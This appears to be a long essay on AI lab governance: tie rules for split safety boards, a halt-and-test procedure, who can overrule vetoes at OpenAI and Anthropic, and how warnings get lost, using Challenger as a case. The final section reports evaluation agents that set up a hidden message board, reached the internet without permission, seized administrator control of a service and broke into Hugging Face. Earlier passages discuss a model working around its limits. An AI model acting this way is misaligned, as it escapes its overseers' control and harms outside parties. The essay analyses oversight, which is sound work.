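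A bill can survive one tied vote in the House of Commons and fail at the next. The Institute for Government explains that the Speaker would vote for a bill at second reading, an early stage, because members will be able to discuss it again, but against it at third reading, because the law should not change without majority support. In July 1974, the Speaker had to explain that recent casting votes against amendments were not votes for the government, and would have been the same if the government had proposed the amendments (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 July 1974 vol 876 c1741*). The convention is not binding, and a later ruling described the Speaker's discretion as absolute (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 November 1976 vol 919 cc659-63*).

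If the six directors adopted these rules, they would get different results from the same vote.

| Rule | Result for the split board |
|---|---|
| A tie counts as a finding of harm (trade commission) | The board has found the run dangerous, if that was the question |
| Four of six must vote to act (election commission) | The run continues, because stopping it is an action |
| The earlier decision stands (Supreme Court) | The chief executive's decision stands |
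| Keep discussing, then make no change without a majority (Speaker Denison) | The board keeps discussing, but the run's status in the meantime is unclear |

Denison's rule is the most useful of these for a safety board, but it needs an addition because a training run, unlike a bill in Parliament, continues during the discussion unless somebody stops it. Until the board reaches a decision, it should choose whichever option is easier to undo. That will usually be a halt, since the company can save the model and resume training later. It can't recover stolen data or undo an attack that a model causes in the meantime.

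### Ways to break a deadlock

The simplest protection against ties is an odd number of members. It requires no extra steps during a crisis, but it works only if everybody votes. The Supreme Court has nine members and still tied when one did not take part. Vacancies can also be hard to fill. In 2023, OpenAI's board couldn't agree on new directors. An odd number also doesn't help if the rules require more than a simple majority, or if two people must both sign, as at Anthropic.

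A casting vote is the fastest way to settle a tie. But the chair has already seen the evidence and voted, so a second vote adds no information. In the example above, the chance of disaster is still 20 per cent after the chair breaks the tie in favour of the run. If a seventh independent member approved it instead, the risk would still be almost 9 per cent, and it would take three such approvals to bring it below 2 per cent. A casting vote is safer if the chair can use it only to halt the work or to order more tests.

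The board could instead escalate the decision to a higher body, such as a controlling foundation or trust. This brings in people who haven't yet taken a side, but they will probably know less about the model and may need several days to read the evidence. Escalation can also make the original members less willing to compromise. The research side can wait if it expects the higher body to agree with it.

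A cooling-off period requires everyone to wait before voting again. Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, it gives people time to reconsider or look for new evidence. If nobody gathers any, the directors may return with the same views. Whether the training run continues during the wait matters more than how long the wait lasts.

In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. It is most useful when they disagree about conditions, such as how many staff can use a model. The company should choose a mediator in advance, because finding one who understands the subject and can see confidential information could take weeks. Some compromises on safety are worthless, however. If one side wants to disconnect a model from the internet and the other does not, disconnecting half of its computers would satisfy neither side and might give no protection.

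In binding expert determination, the two sides give an expert a specific question and agree in advance to accept the answer. Companies often use this method to value a business or settle a dispute over accounts. An expert could tell the directors whether a model had deliberately bypassed a restriction or had only followed a badly written instruction, but could not properly tell them how much risk to accept, because that depends on the directors' values. Few people have the necessary knowledge, and many of them work for competitors, so the company would need to find an expert and arrange access before a dispute began.

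Companies with two equal owners sometimes have a buy-out clause. In one common version, either owner can name a price for half the company, and the other must buy or sell at that price. This settles who controls the company, but it doesn't make a risky training run safer. It also tends to give control to the owner who worries less about the risk.

For example, suppose two people each own half of a company that will be worth $100 billion if a training run succeeds and nothing if it causes a disaster. One owner puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, which makes half the company worth $49.5 billion to that owner. The other puts it at 20 per cent, which makes half worth only $40 billion. At any price in between, the optimistic owner will want to buy the other's half and the cautious one will want to sell. After the sale, the optimist has sole control and the person most likely to object has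 left. The price doesn't reflect the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

As a last resort, a court can appoint a custodian to run a company registered in Delaware. Section 226 of Delaware's corporation law allows this when the directors are too divided to reach the required vote, the business is suffering or faces irreparable harm, and the shareholders can't end the division. OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses are both Delaware corporations. But the OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors of its business, so a court would probably expect it to do that first. A custodian's main task is also to keep the business going rather than to decide whether a model is dangerous.

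The courts are far too slow to settle a dispute over a training run. In the best-known recent case, the two founders of TransPerfect, a translation company, could not agree on how to run it. The litigation began in 2014, the court ordered a custodian to sell the company in 2015, and one founder bought out the other in 2018.

### Boards at Microsoft and OpenAI, DeepMind and Thinking Machines

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. The online post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* mentions the board when discussing how much say Microsoft had over OpenAI's models. Neither company appears to have published the board's voting rules or explained whether it still meets. The reported disputes about the board were over whether OpenAI and Microsoft had bypassed it.

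In winter 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an account by the reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

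A later dispute concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review at all. Windows Central describes a screenshot, reportedly from the Slack messages of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In it, Altman indicated that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need to go to the joint board. OpenAI's top lawyer reportedly contradicted this.

These accounts come from people involved in a bitter conflict over Altman's leadership, and they don't establish that anyone deliberately evaded a review. But they do show a problem that a tie rule would not have solved. Before a board can vote, somebody has to decide whether the release needs its approval. If that person is the executive who wants to release the model, they can avoid the vote. A company could prevent this by letting any board member require a review of a model, and by having the board confirm its approval directly to the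 engineers who release it.

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, reportedly proposed a different structure. It spent several years seeking more independence from Google, and one plan was for a board divided equally among Google, DeepMind and outsiders. If each group voted as a bloc, the board could not tie. The outsiders would decide whenever Google and DeepMind disagreed, but Google and DeepMind could outvote the outsiders whenever the two companies agreed. That would protect DeepMind from its owner better than it would protect the public from a project that both companies wanted. Requiring all three groups to agree would have given each a veto.

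Google never adopted the plan, and the talks on greater independence ended in 2021. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A disagreement between Google and DeepMind over a model can therefore go up to Pichai, and outsiders have no vote.

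Murati later founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, where a reported proposal would have made deadlock on the board impossible. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) described a report by The Information about a $2 billion investment that the company was negotiating. The terms would give Murati a board vote equal to all the other votes combined, plus one. With five other directors, she would have six of the 11 votes and could outvote all of them together.

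This is fast and makes clear who is responsible, but it turns the board into an advisory body. In the earlier five-member example, one member deciding alone would do worse than a company that refused every project. The reports don't make clear whether the final deal included the weighted vote. Murati was still chief executive in January 2026, when *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that several important employees had left.

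The best-known example of a divided AI committee comes from "AI 2027", a fictional scenario in which a narrow vote determines whether a company slows down after finding evidence that its model is misaligned. The scenario can help readers imagine the pressure on such a committee, but it isn't evidence of how a real one would vote.

### A procedure for the split board

The six directors could have avoided most of these problems by agreeing in advance on how to handle a tie. The following procedure combines a temporary halt, a test, a deadline and a final decider. Ten days is only an example, and the right length would depend on the test.

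| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any three directors can order a halt. Staff save the model and stop training. |
| 1 | Each director writes down their estimate of the risk and a test result that would change their vote. The board chooses a test. |
| 2–7 | Evaluators run the test. |
| 8 | All the directors receive the results at the same time. Each side submits a written plan. |
| 9 | The board votes again. Training can resume only with four votes. |
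| 10 | The halt expires. If the board is still tied, the final decider chooses one of the two plans that day. |

Three directors, half the board, can order the ten-day halt because it is short and easy to reverse, but the same three can't renew it when it ends. The final decider can let training resume, with or without conditions, or stop it for longer. If the final decider can't be reached, a named deputy takes over, and the run stays stopped until one of them decides. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches is a faster version of the first step.

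The directors have to say in advance which test results would change their minds, because otherwise each side can explain away a result it doesn't like. They disagree about why the model worked around its limits. The three who favour continuing think that unclear instructions confused it. Evaluators could give it clear instructions and new opportunities to work around its limits, then count how often it takes them. If it still takes them, those three directors should change their minds. If it stops, the other three should be more willing to continue, provided there is no sign that the model recognised the test.

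A director who can't name any test result that would change their mind probably disagrees about how much risk is acceptable. If no director on either side can name one, the board should send the decision to the final decider on the first day, since waiting for a test wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

The test also has to be accurate enough to affect the decision. After the three-three split, the chance of disaster was 20 per cent. Suppose the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance of disaster falls to 2.7 per cent, which is still above the limit of 2 per cent. The company should stop the run whether the model passes or fails, so there is no point in spending a week on that test. If the test instead catches 95 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe ones, a pass lowers the chance of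 disaster to 1.3 per cent, and the company can continue.

With the better test, halting is worthwhile. If a ten-day delay loses one-thirtieth of the benefit of a successful run, halting to test has an expected value of about 0.23, where success is again worth 1 and a disaster −50. Abandoning the run is worth 0, and continuing without a test is worth −9.2. These figures assume that the members judged independently and that nothing goes wrong during the halt. A board won't know its own numbers this precisely, but it can ask its evaluators how often the test would miss a dangerous model.

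### Objections to the procedure

The most obvious danger is that three directors who oppose the whole project could delay it by ordering one halt after another. If they did so after every 20 days of training, a 12-week run would take almost 18 weeks. The board could limit them to one halt per run unless they present new evidence, but someone would then have to judge whether the evidence is new. An independent director could do that, preferably not the final decider, who might allow another delay to avoid a hard decision.

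The side that wants to continue can also delay. If executives know the halt will expire, they can be slow to give evaluators the computers or data they need, and then argue that the test found nothing. The procedure should extend the deadline by a day for each day the company fails to provide what it promised. Evaluators might then be tempted to prolong the halt by asking for more and more data. Listing the necessary data and computers on the first day would reduce this problem.

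Everyone will also try to predict what the final decider will do. If that person is a chief executive who wants to continue, the research side has no reason to make concessions during the ten days. The procedure therefore makes the decider choose between two written plans, a method called final-offer arbitration that some labour contracts use to settle pay disputes. Each side has a reason to write a moderate plan, because an extreme one makes it easier for the decider to choose the other. Both plans could still be bad, so the decider should be able to reject both if neither would keep the risk within a limit the board had set in advance. The run would then stay stopped.

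Others would object that a company can't stop for ten days while its competitors keep working. Ten days is about a quarter of the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November, and the company could use the idle computers for other work. But, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the halt would set the company back further if AI greatly sped up research. The company would need to prepare its tests before training began so that it could shorten the halt without weakening the evidence.

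A deadline can also force a decision before the evidence is ready, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in tasks that take weeks. The final decider could then extend the halt, and should give a written reason and a new date. But without any deadline, the dispute would end in the default, and the directors who preferred that outcome would have little reason to look for better evidence.

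## Who can overrule or replace the people who say no

The procedure for a split board ends with a final decider who can keep a training run stopped. That power is weak if the chief executive can dismiss the decider for using it. People who want the work to go ahead may be able to replace whoever refused, reverse the refusal, or make it too difficult to maintain. Veto holders know this in advance, so a director who expects to lose their seat after one refusal has a reason to save that refusal for a worse case.

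Suppose a safety committee reviews five dangerous projects, one after another. All five deserve refusal, but the expected harm from each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A committee with secure seats refuses them all and prevents 250 units of harm on average. Now suppose the members lose their seats after their first refusal, and their replacements approve everything. Their best strategy is to refuse the first project only if its expected harm is above 74. The threshold falls to 70, 63 and 50 for the next three projects, and if they still have their seats, they refuse the fifth whatever its expected harm. On average they prevent 78 units, less than a third as much, although the committee's formal powers are the same.

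### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

The charity that controlled OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Three left that year, and the remaining six reportedly reached a stalemate over whom to appoint. Three of the six worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

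The empty seats made it easier to dismiss Altman because four votes were now a majority. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had considered for at least a year removing Altman, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Sutskever sent the outside directors, at their request, a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati.

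On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, but had no seat on the board. On 20 November it announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and made clear it would hire OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). In their letter, they demanded that the directors resign and bring Altman back. Sutskever also signed it, and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

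Late on 21 November, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Altman regained a board seat the following March.

In 2024 Toner gave a fuller account of the directors' reasons. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board hired a law firm to review the dismissal. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and said Altman's conduct had not required removal. The full review remains private, and the board that commissioned it had taken over from the directors whose decision was under review.

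Former directors testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's case against OpenAI that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

### What the reversal shows

The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last, because OpenAI could not operate without its staff and Microsoft had offered them jobs. That offer let Microsoft influence the outcome without needing a vote. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

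The case is weaker evidence about a veto over a particular model, because the directors were not trying to halt one. Employees who would resign over their chief executive might accept a month's delay, which would leave their jobs and most of the value of their shares intact. Staff can also push for more caution, as the 1,300 employees who petitioned the US government in July did. The directors also made their position harder by refusing to explain themselves. A committee that could show staff an alarming test result might keep more support.

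*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines companies that take investors' money but let a separate group sacrifice profit for a mission. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while the directors and several leading researchers who cared about safety left. That slightly overstates the losses, because D'Angelo had voted for the dismissal and kept his seat. We also can't know how careful OpenAI would have been if the directors had done nothing. But because of the dismissal, three of the four directors lost the positions from which they could have objected again.

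### Ben & Jerry's

An owner can defeat directors it cannot easily dismiss, as happened at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. In response, several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever.

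Unilever could overrule the directors without removing them. In 2022 it gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had tried to prevent. Later it separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company.

An AI company could get around a committee in a similar way. If the committee controls only the company's own releases, executives might license the model to another firm or move the work to a subsidiary that the committee doesn't oversee. OpenAI's agreement with California reduces this danger by covering the corporation's controlled affiliates as well, but a firm that merely buys a licence would not be a controlled affiliate.

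### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI before the crisis, designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It holds a special kind of share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangement keeps trustees from having any financial interest in the company so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC, was one of the first five trustees.

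The Trust was slow to use its power, and at one stage it had filled only one of the three seats it was entitled to. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes in a reassessment of the Trust that its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the Trust, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in a dispute between the two groups.

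The original design also let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the Trust without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Fried calls this a kill switch and thinks it makes the Trust workable, because trustees who fear dismissal will not push investors too far. The same fear would discourage them from refusing a profitable but dangerous project, as in the example of the five projects.

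It is hard to establish exactly how stockholders could override the Trust. In the September 2026 charter, loops found nothing that would let them do so, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

### The listing prospectus

Anthropic filed its public prospectus in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. Its first confidential draft had relied on the Trust alone for control, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a single Class F share for the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote in most stockholder votes, however many other shares Anthropic issues.

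The founders vote among themselves on how to use the share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if they can't reach a majority, the share follows the public's votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

Together, the founders and the Trust choose the whole board.

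| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Three | The Trust |
| Three | Stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1 per cent of the vote |
| One | The Trust nominates; the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal |

Anthropic's founders are likely to control its nominating committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from the usual stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee.

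The prospectus indicates that the Trust can be sure of only three of the seven board votes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss report published days earlier, described the Trust as more powerful, able to choose four directors and stop company decisions. According to the prospectus, the seventh director has to be acceptable to both sides, which could produce a fair-minded tie-breaker. But either side can also keep the seat empty, which would favour the founders if the chief executive still has a casting vote.

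The trustees can't dismiss Amodei directly and have to act through directors (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). According to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Their right to approve some Risk Reports comes from a company policy, which the board can amend.

### Is the Trust a real check?

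Sceptics have argued for years that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may have no real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not said how large a majority they would need. The same writer later obtained the company's charter, which gave voting thresholds, and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the concerns remained in some form.

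The listing raises a new version of this worry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees join them. Employees vote on certain matters through another class of share, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Fried and Reiter wrote that investors could overrule the Trust and would do so to protect their profits. If Mowshowitz is right, the people whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check now share that power. The employees' votes might still protect the Trust, since the founders would have to persuade the staff. Voting rights would then give employees some of the influence that OpenAI's staff got by threatening to leave.

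The law may also limit what directors chosen by the Trust can do. After the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, observed that these directors also owe duties to stockholders, and thought they probably couldn't do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh its public purpose and the people its work affects. A board that considered all three carefully could probably defend a costly refusal in court, though it is less certain that the board would want to.

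The four trustees in office at the time of the prospectus were Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That criticism is reasonable if the trustees must approve a Risk Report, but weaker if their main job is choosing directors.

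Anthropic argues that the Trust gives the public a voice it would not have in an ordinary company, and that the founders protect the mission from investors. The prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from taking risks. The structure also protects the board well against a takeover or impatient shareholders. After most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace them all at once.

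None of this removes commercial pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, and that Anthropic can ask Google for another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Google also rents computers to Anthropic and sells competing models. Most of Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, but an investor can apply pressure without one, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

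### Control by a founder or parent company

Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta because his shares carry extra votes, so he can choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. Sundar Pichai runs Alphabet, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes.

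One person, or two at Alphabet, can replace anyone who objects to a decision about a model, so these companies are unlikely to suffer a lasting deadlock and nobody else inside them has an independent veto. A safety officer at Meta can refuse to approve a model only as long as Zuckerberg lets the refusal stand. The rules that give founders this control are not permanent. The Legal 500 mentions a Delaware lawsuit this autumn against a change to Meta's shares that would preserve Zuckerberg's control.

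Anthropic's arrangement falls between Meta's and OpenAI's. Seven founders share the controlling vote and the Trust chooses at least three directors, so Amodei cannot settle a dispute alone the way Zuckerberg can.

### The case for one accountable decider

Supporters of founder control argue that when one person decides, everyone knows whom to blame. A single decider can also stop work quickly. Fried warned Gioino that having to win over the Trust or its directors could slow a fast-moving business. When Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI and founded their own companies, neither set up a separate guardian for the mission.

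Investors have often done well from founder control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's data on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Some of the difference may arise because only the most sought-after companies can persuade investors to accept fewer votes. Share prices are also a poor guide to decisions whose worst harms would fall on people who own no shares.

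The main weakness in the argument is the word "accountable", because blame matters only if somebody can act on it, and nobody can dismiss a founder who controls the votes. The Straits Times reported that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised such issues at its annual meetings. A later payment can compensate some victims, but in a catastrophe it would come too late.

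A company can keep a veto and still get most of the benefits of having one person decide. The chief executive could make every ordinary decision alone, while a separate committee could veto only a short list of dangerous ones. The executive would remain responsible for whatever the committee allowed.

### Protections for people who refuse

Several protections make a veto harder to defeat. The table compares them at the two companies that have a body outside management.

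| Protection | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | None published | One year, renewable |
| Removal only for cause | None published | None known |
| Own budget, staff and lawyers | Company must supply reasonable resources; no public sign of dedicated staff | None known |
| Duty to the mission | Must consider only the mission in safety decisions | Balances the public's interests with stockholders' |
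| Outside enforcement | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The company, and groups of large, long-standing stockholders |

A fixed term helps only if it is long enough to outlast a dispute. Bernanke had a 14-year term as a governor of the Federal Reserve, and the president could legally remove him only for cause, meaning misconduct or neglect, not an unwelcome decision. His term as a trustee is one year, and the other trustees decide whether to renew it. That is safer than leaving the choice to Amodei, but a trustee who annoys the others could be gone within months.

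A committee also needs its own lawyers, because the company may first respond to a refusal with a legal opinion that the committee had no right to refuse. If the only lawyers work for the chief executive, part-time directors will find it hard to dispute that opinion. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

OpenAI's committee has the stronger duty and the stronger enforcers, but the committee's protections could change. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive. Fried expects that if the structure lowers the share price, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

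Directors whom nobody can remove may use their power badly or for purposes nobody foresaw, as Unilever discovered. The more secure a committee's seats are, the more precisely the company should define what the committee can stop and for how long. The company could also let a large majority of the full board reverse a refusal, after a fixed wait and with published reasons, while the committee's members keep their seats. In the example of the five projects, a committee with secure seats would still prevent 125 units of harm on average if the board overruled it half the time, compared with 78 for a committee that loses its seats after one refusal.

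## What evidence and objections reach the people who decide

A committee whose members can't be dismissed may still approve dangerous work if nobody tells it about the danger. By the time a board votes, staff have usually condensed thousands of test results into a short report, and several managers have decided which doubts to include. In one of the best-documented cases, a warning failed to reach the officials who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

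### The Challenger teleconference

NASA reviewed each launch in stages. Contractors certified the parts they had built, and project managers at NASA's centres checked them. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, then held his own review, followed by Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight at headquarters. No one raised a problem with Challenger's booster rockets at Moore's review on 15 January.

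On 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, learned that the forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). They were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that stopped hot gas escaping through the joints, because cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal a gap. On the coldest earlier launch, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past some of them.

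That evening Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, later reconstructed the call from testimony. Bob Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, and the company's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, agreed. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, disputed the engineers' reasoning.

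Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol left the call for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went on arguing against the launch until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision among themselves. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that the managers never polled the engineers.

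When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a case for launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss at NASA, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA staff had not heard the argument in Utah, so it sounded to them as if Thiokol had simply reconsidered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, kept objecting after the call ended. NASA's managers told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

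Around 11.30 that night, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships due to recover the boosters from the sea. They didn't mention the seals, because Mulloy thought the issue was one for his own level and that Thiokol had now settled it. At five the next morning they told William Lucas, who directed NASA's centre in Alabama, that there had been a concern and it was resolved. Lucas was outside the chain of launch decisions and took it no further.

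| Who | What they heard about the seals |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's managers | Two engineers arguing strongly against the launch, and none arguing for it |
| NASA's booster managers | A recommendation not to launch, then its reversal |
| Lucas | Some Thiokol staff had been worried, but everyone now agreed |
| Aldrich, Moore and the launch director | Nothing |

The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if he had known. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the others would have either. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

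### Who had to prove what

The managers had some reason for doubt. When they asked Boisjoly to put a number on the risk, he couldn't. Soot had also got past the seals in a launch at 75°F, so cold was evidently not the only cause. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That night its staff were trying instead to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. The default had changed from staying on the ground to launching, though nobody had proposed the change.

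The company's records already contained stronger evidence. The discussion that evening compared only flights with damaged seals, and the Commission later added the flights without damage. All four launches with seals at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, so even if everything said that evening had reached Moore, he would have heard a weaker case than the data supported.

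Other information had failed to reach senior managers long before the teleconference. Mulloy's office did not classify damage to the seals as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office never received the reports that an anomaly would have required. Mulloy had also formally restricted launches because of the seals and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row, without Moore or Aldrich knowing. The Rogers Commission found that as the problems grew, NASA played them down in briefings to its managers.

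### How much silence is worth

People at the top of an organisation often treat the absence of objections as evidence that a project is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objections reach them. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of projects were unsafe and the highest acceptable risk was just under 2 per cent. Suppose engineers object to 90 per cent of unsafe projects and 10 per cent of safe ones. If every objection reaches the board, a project that arrives without one has a 1.2 per cent chance of being unsafe, so the board can approve it.

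Suppose objections must pass through four levels of management, and each level passes on 80 per cent of those it receives, so only 41 per cent reach the board. A project that arrives without an objection then has a 6.8 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the board should refuse it. The board can rely on the absence of an objection only if at least 93 per cent of objections reach it, which requires each level to pass on more than 98 per cent. Few managers could promise that, particularly when they believe they have resolved a problem and needn't report it. A direct route from engineers to the board would help more than a small improvement at each level.

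### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that their test environment was failing before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not described any action by the team |
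| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of a shared service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
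| 11–13 July | | The models broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert led investigators to the break-in | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs |

Two groups of staff had therefore seen the message board by the end of June. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July either did not know about the board or did not grasp why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security fault in one piece of software, fixed it, and let the tests resume. The break-in began four days later. If the leaders had known that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages for weeks, they would have had a reason to ask whether the models themselves were safe to run.

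In the Challenger case, Thiokol's engineers made an explicit recommendation and their managers reversed it, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI called for the evaluations to stop before the break-in and was overruled. Staff seem to have noticed separate parts of the problem without anyone connecting them. The warnings also look clearer in hindsight, because investigators now know which of the many alerts in those weeks mattered. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as having missed several signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them sooner.

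Better detection would have solved only part of this. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but people had already looked into an alert from 27 June and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a more direct remedy because it puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue. OpenAI's report did not name who can stop an activity after an incident or who can approve restarting it. OpenAI promised to clarify this, which suggests that it was unclear in July.

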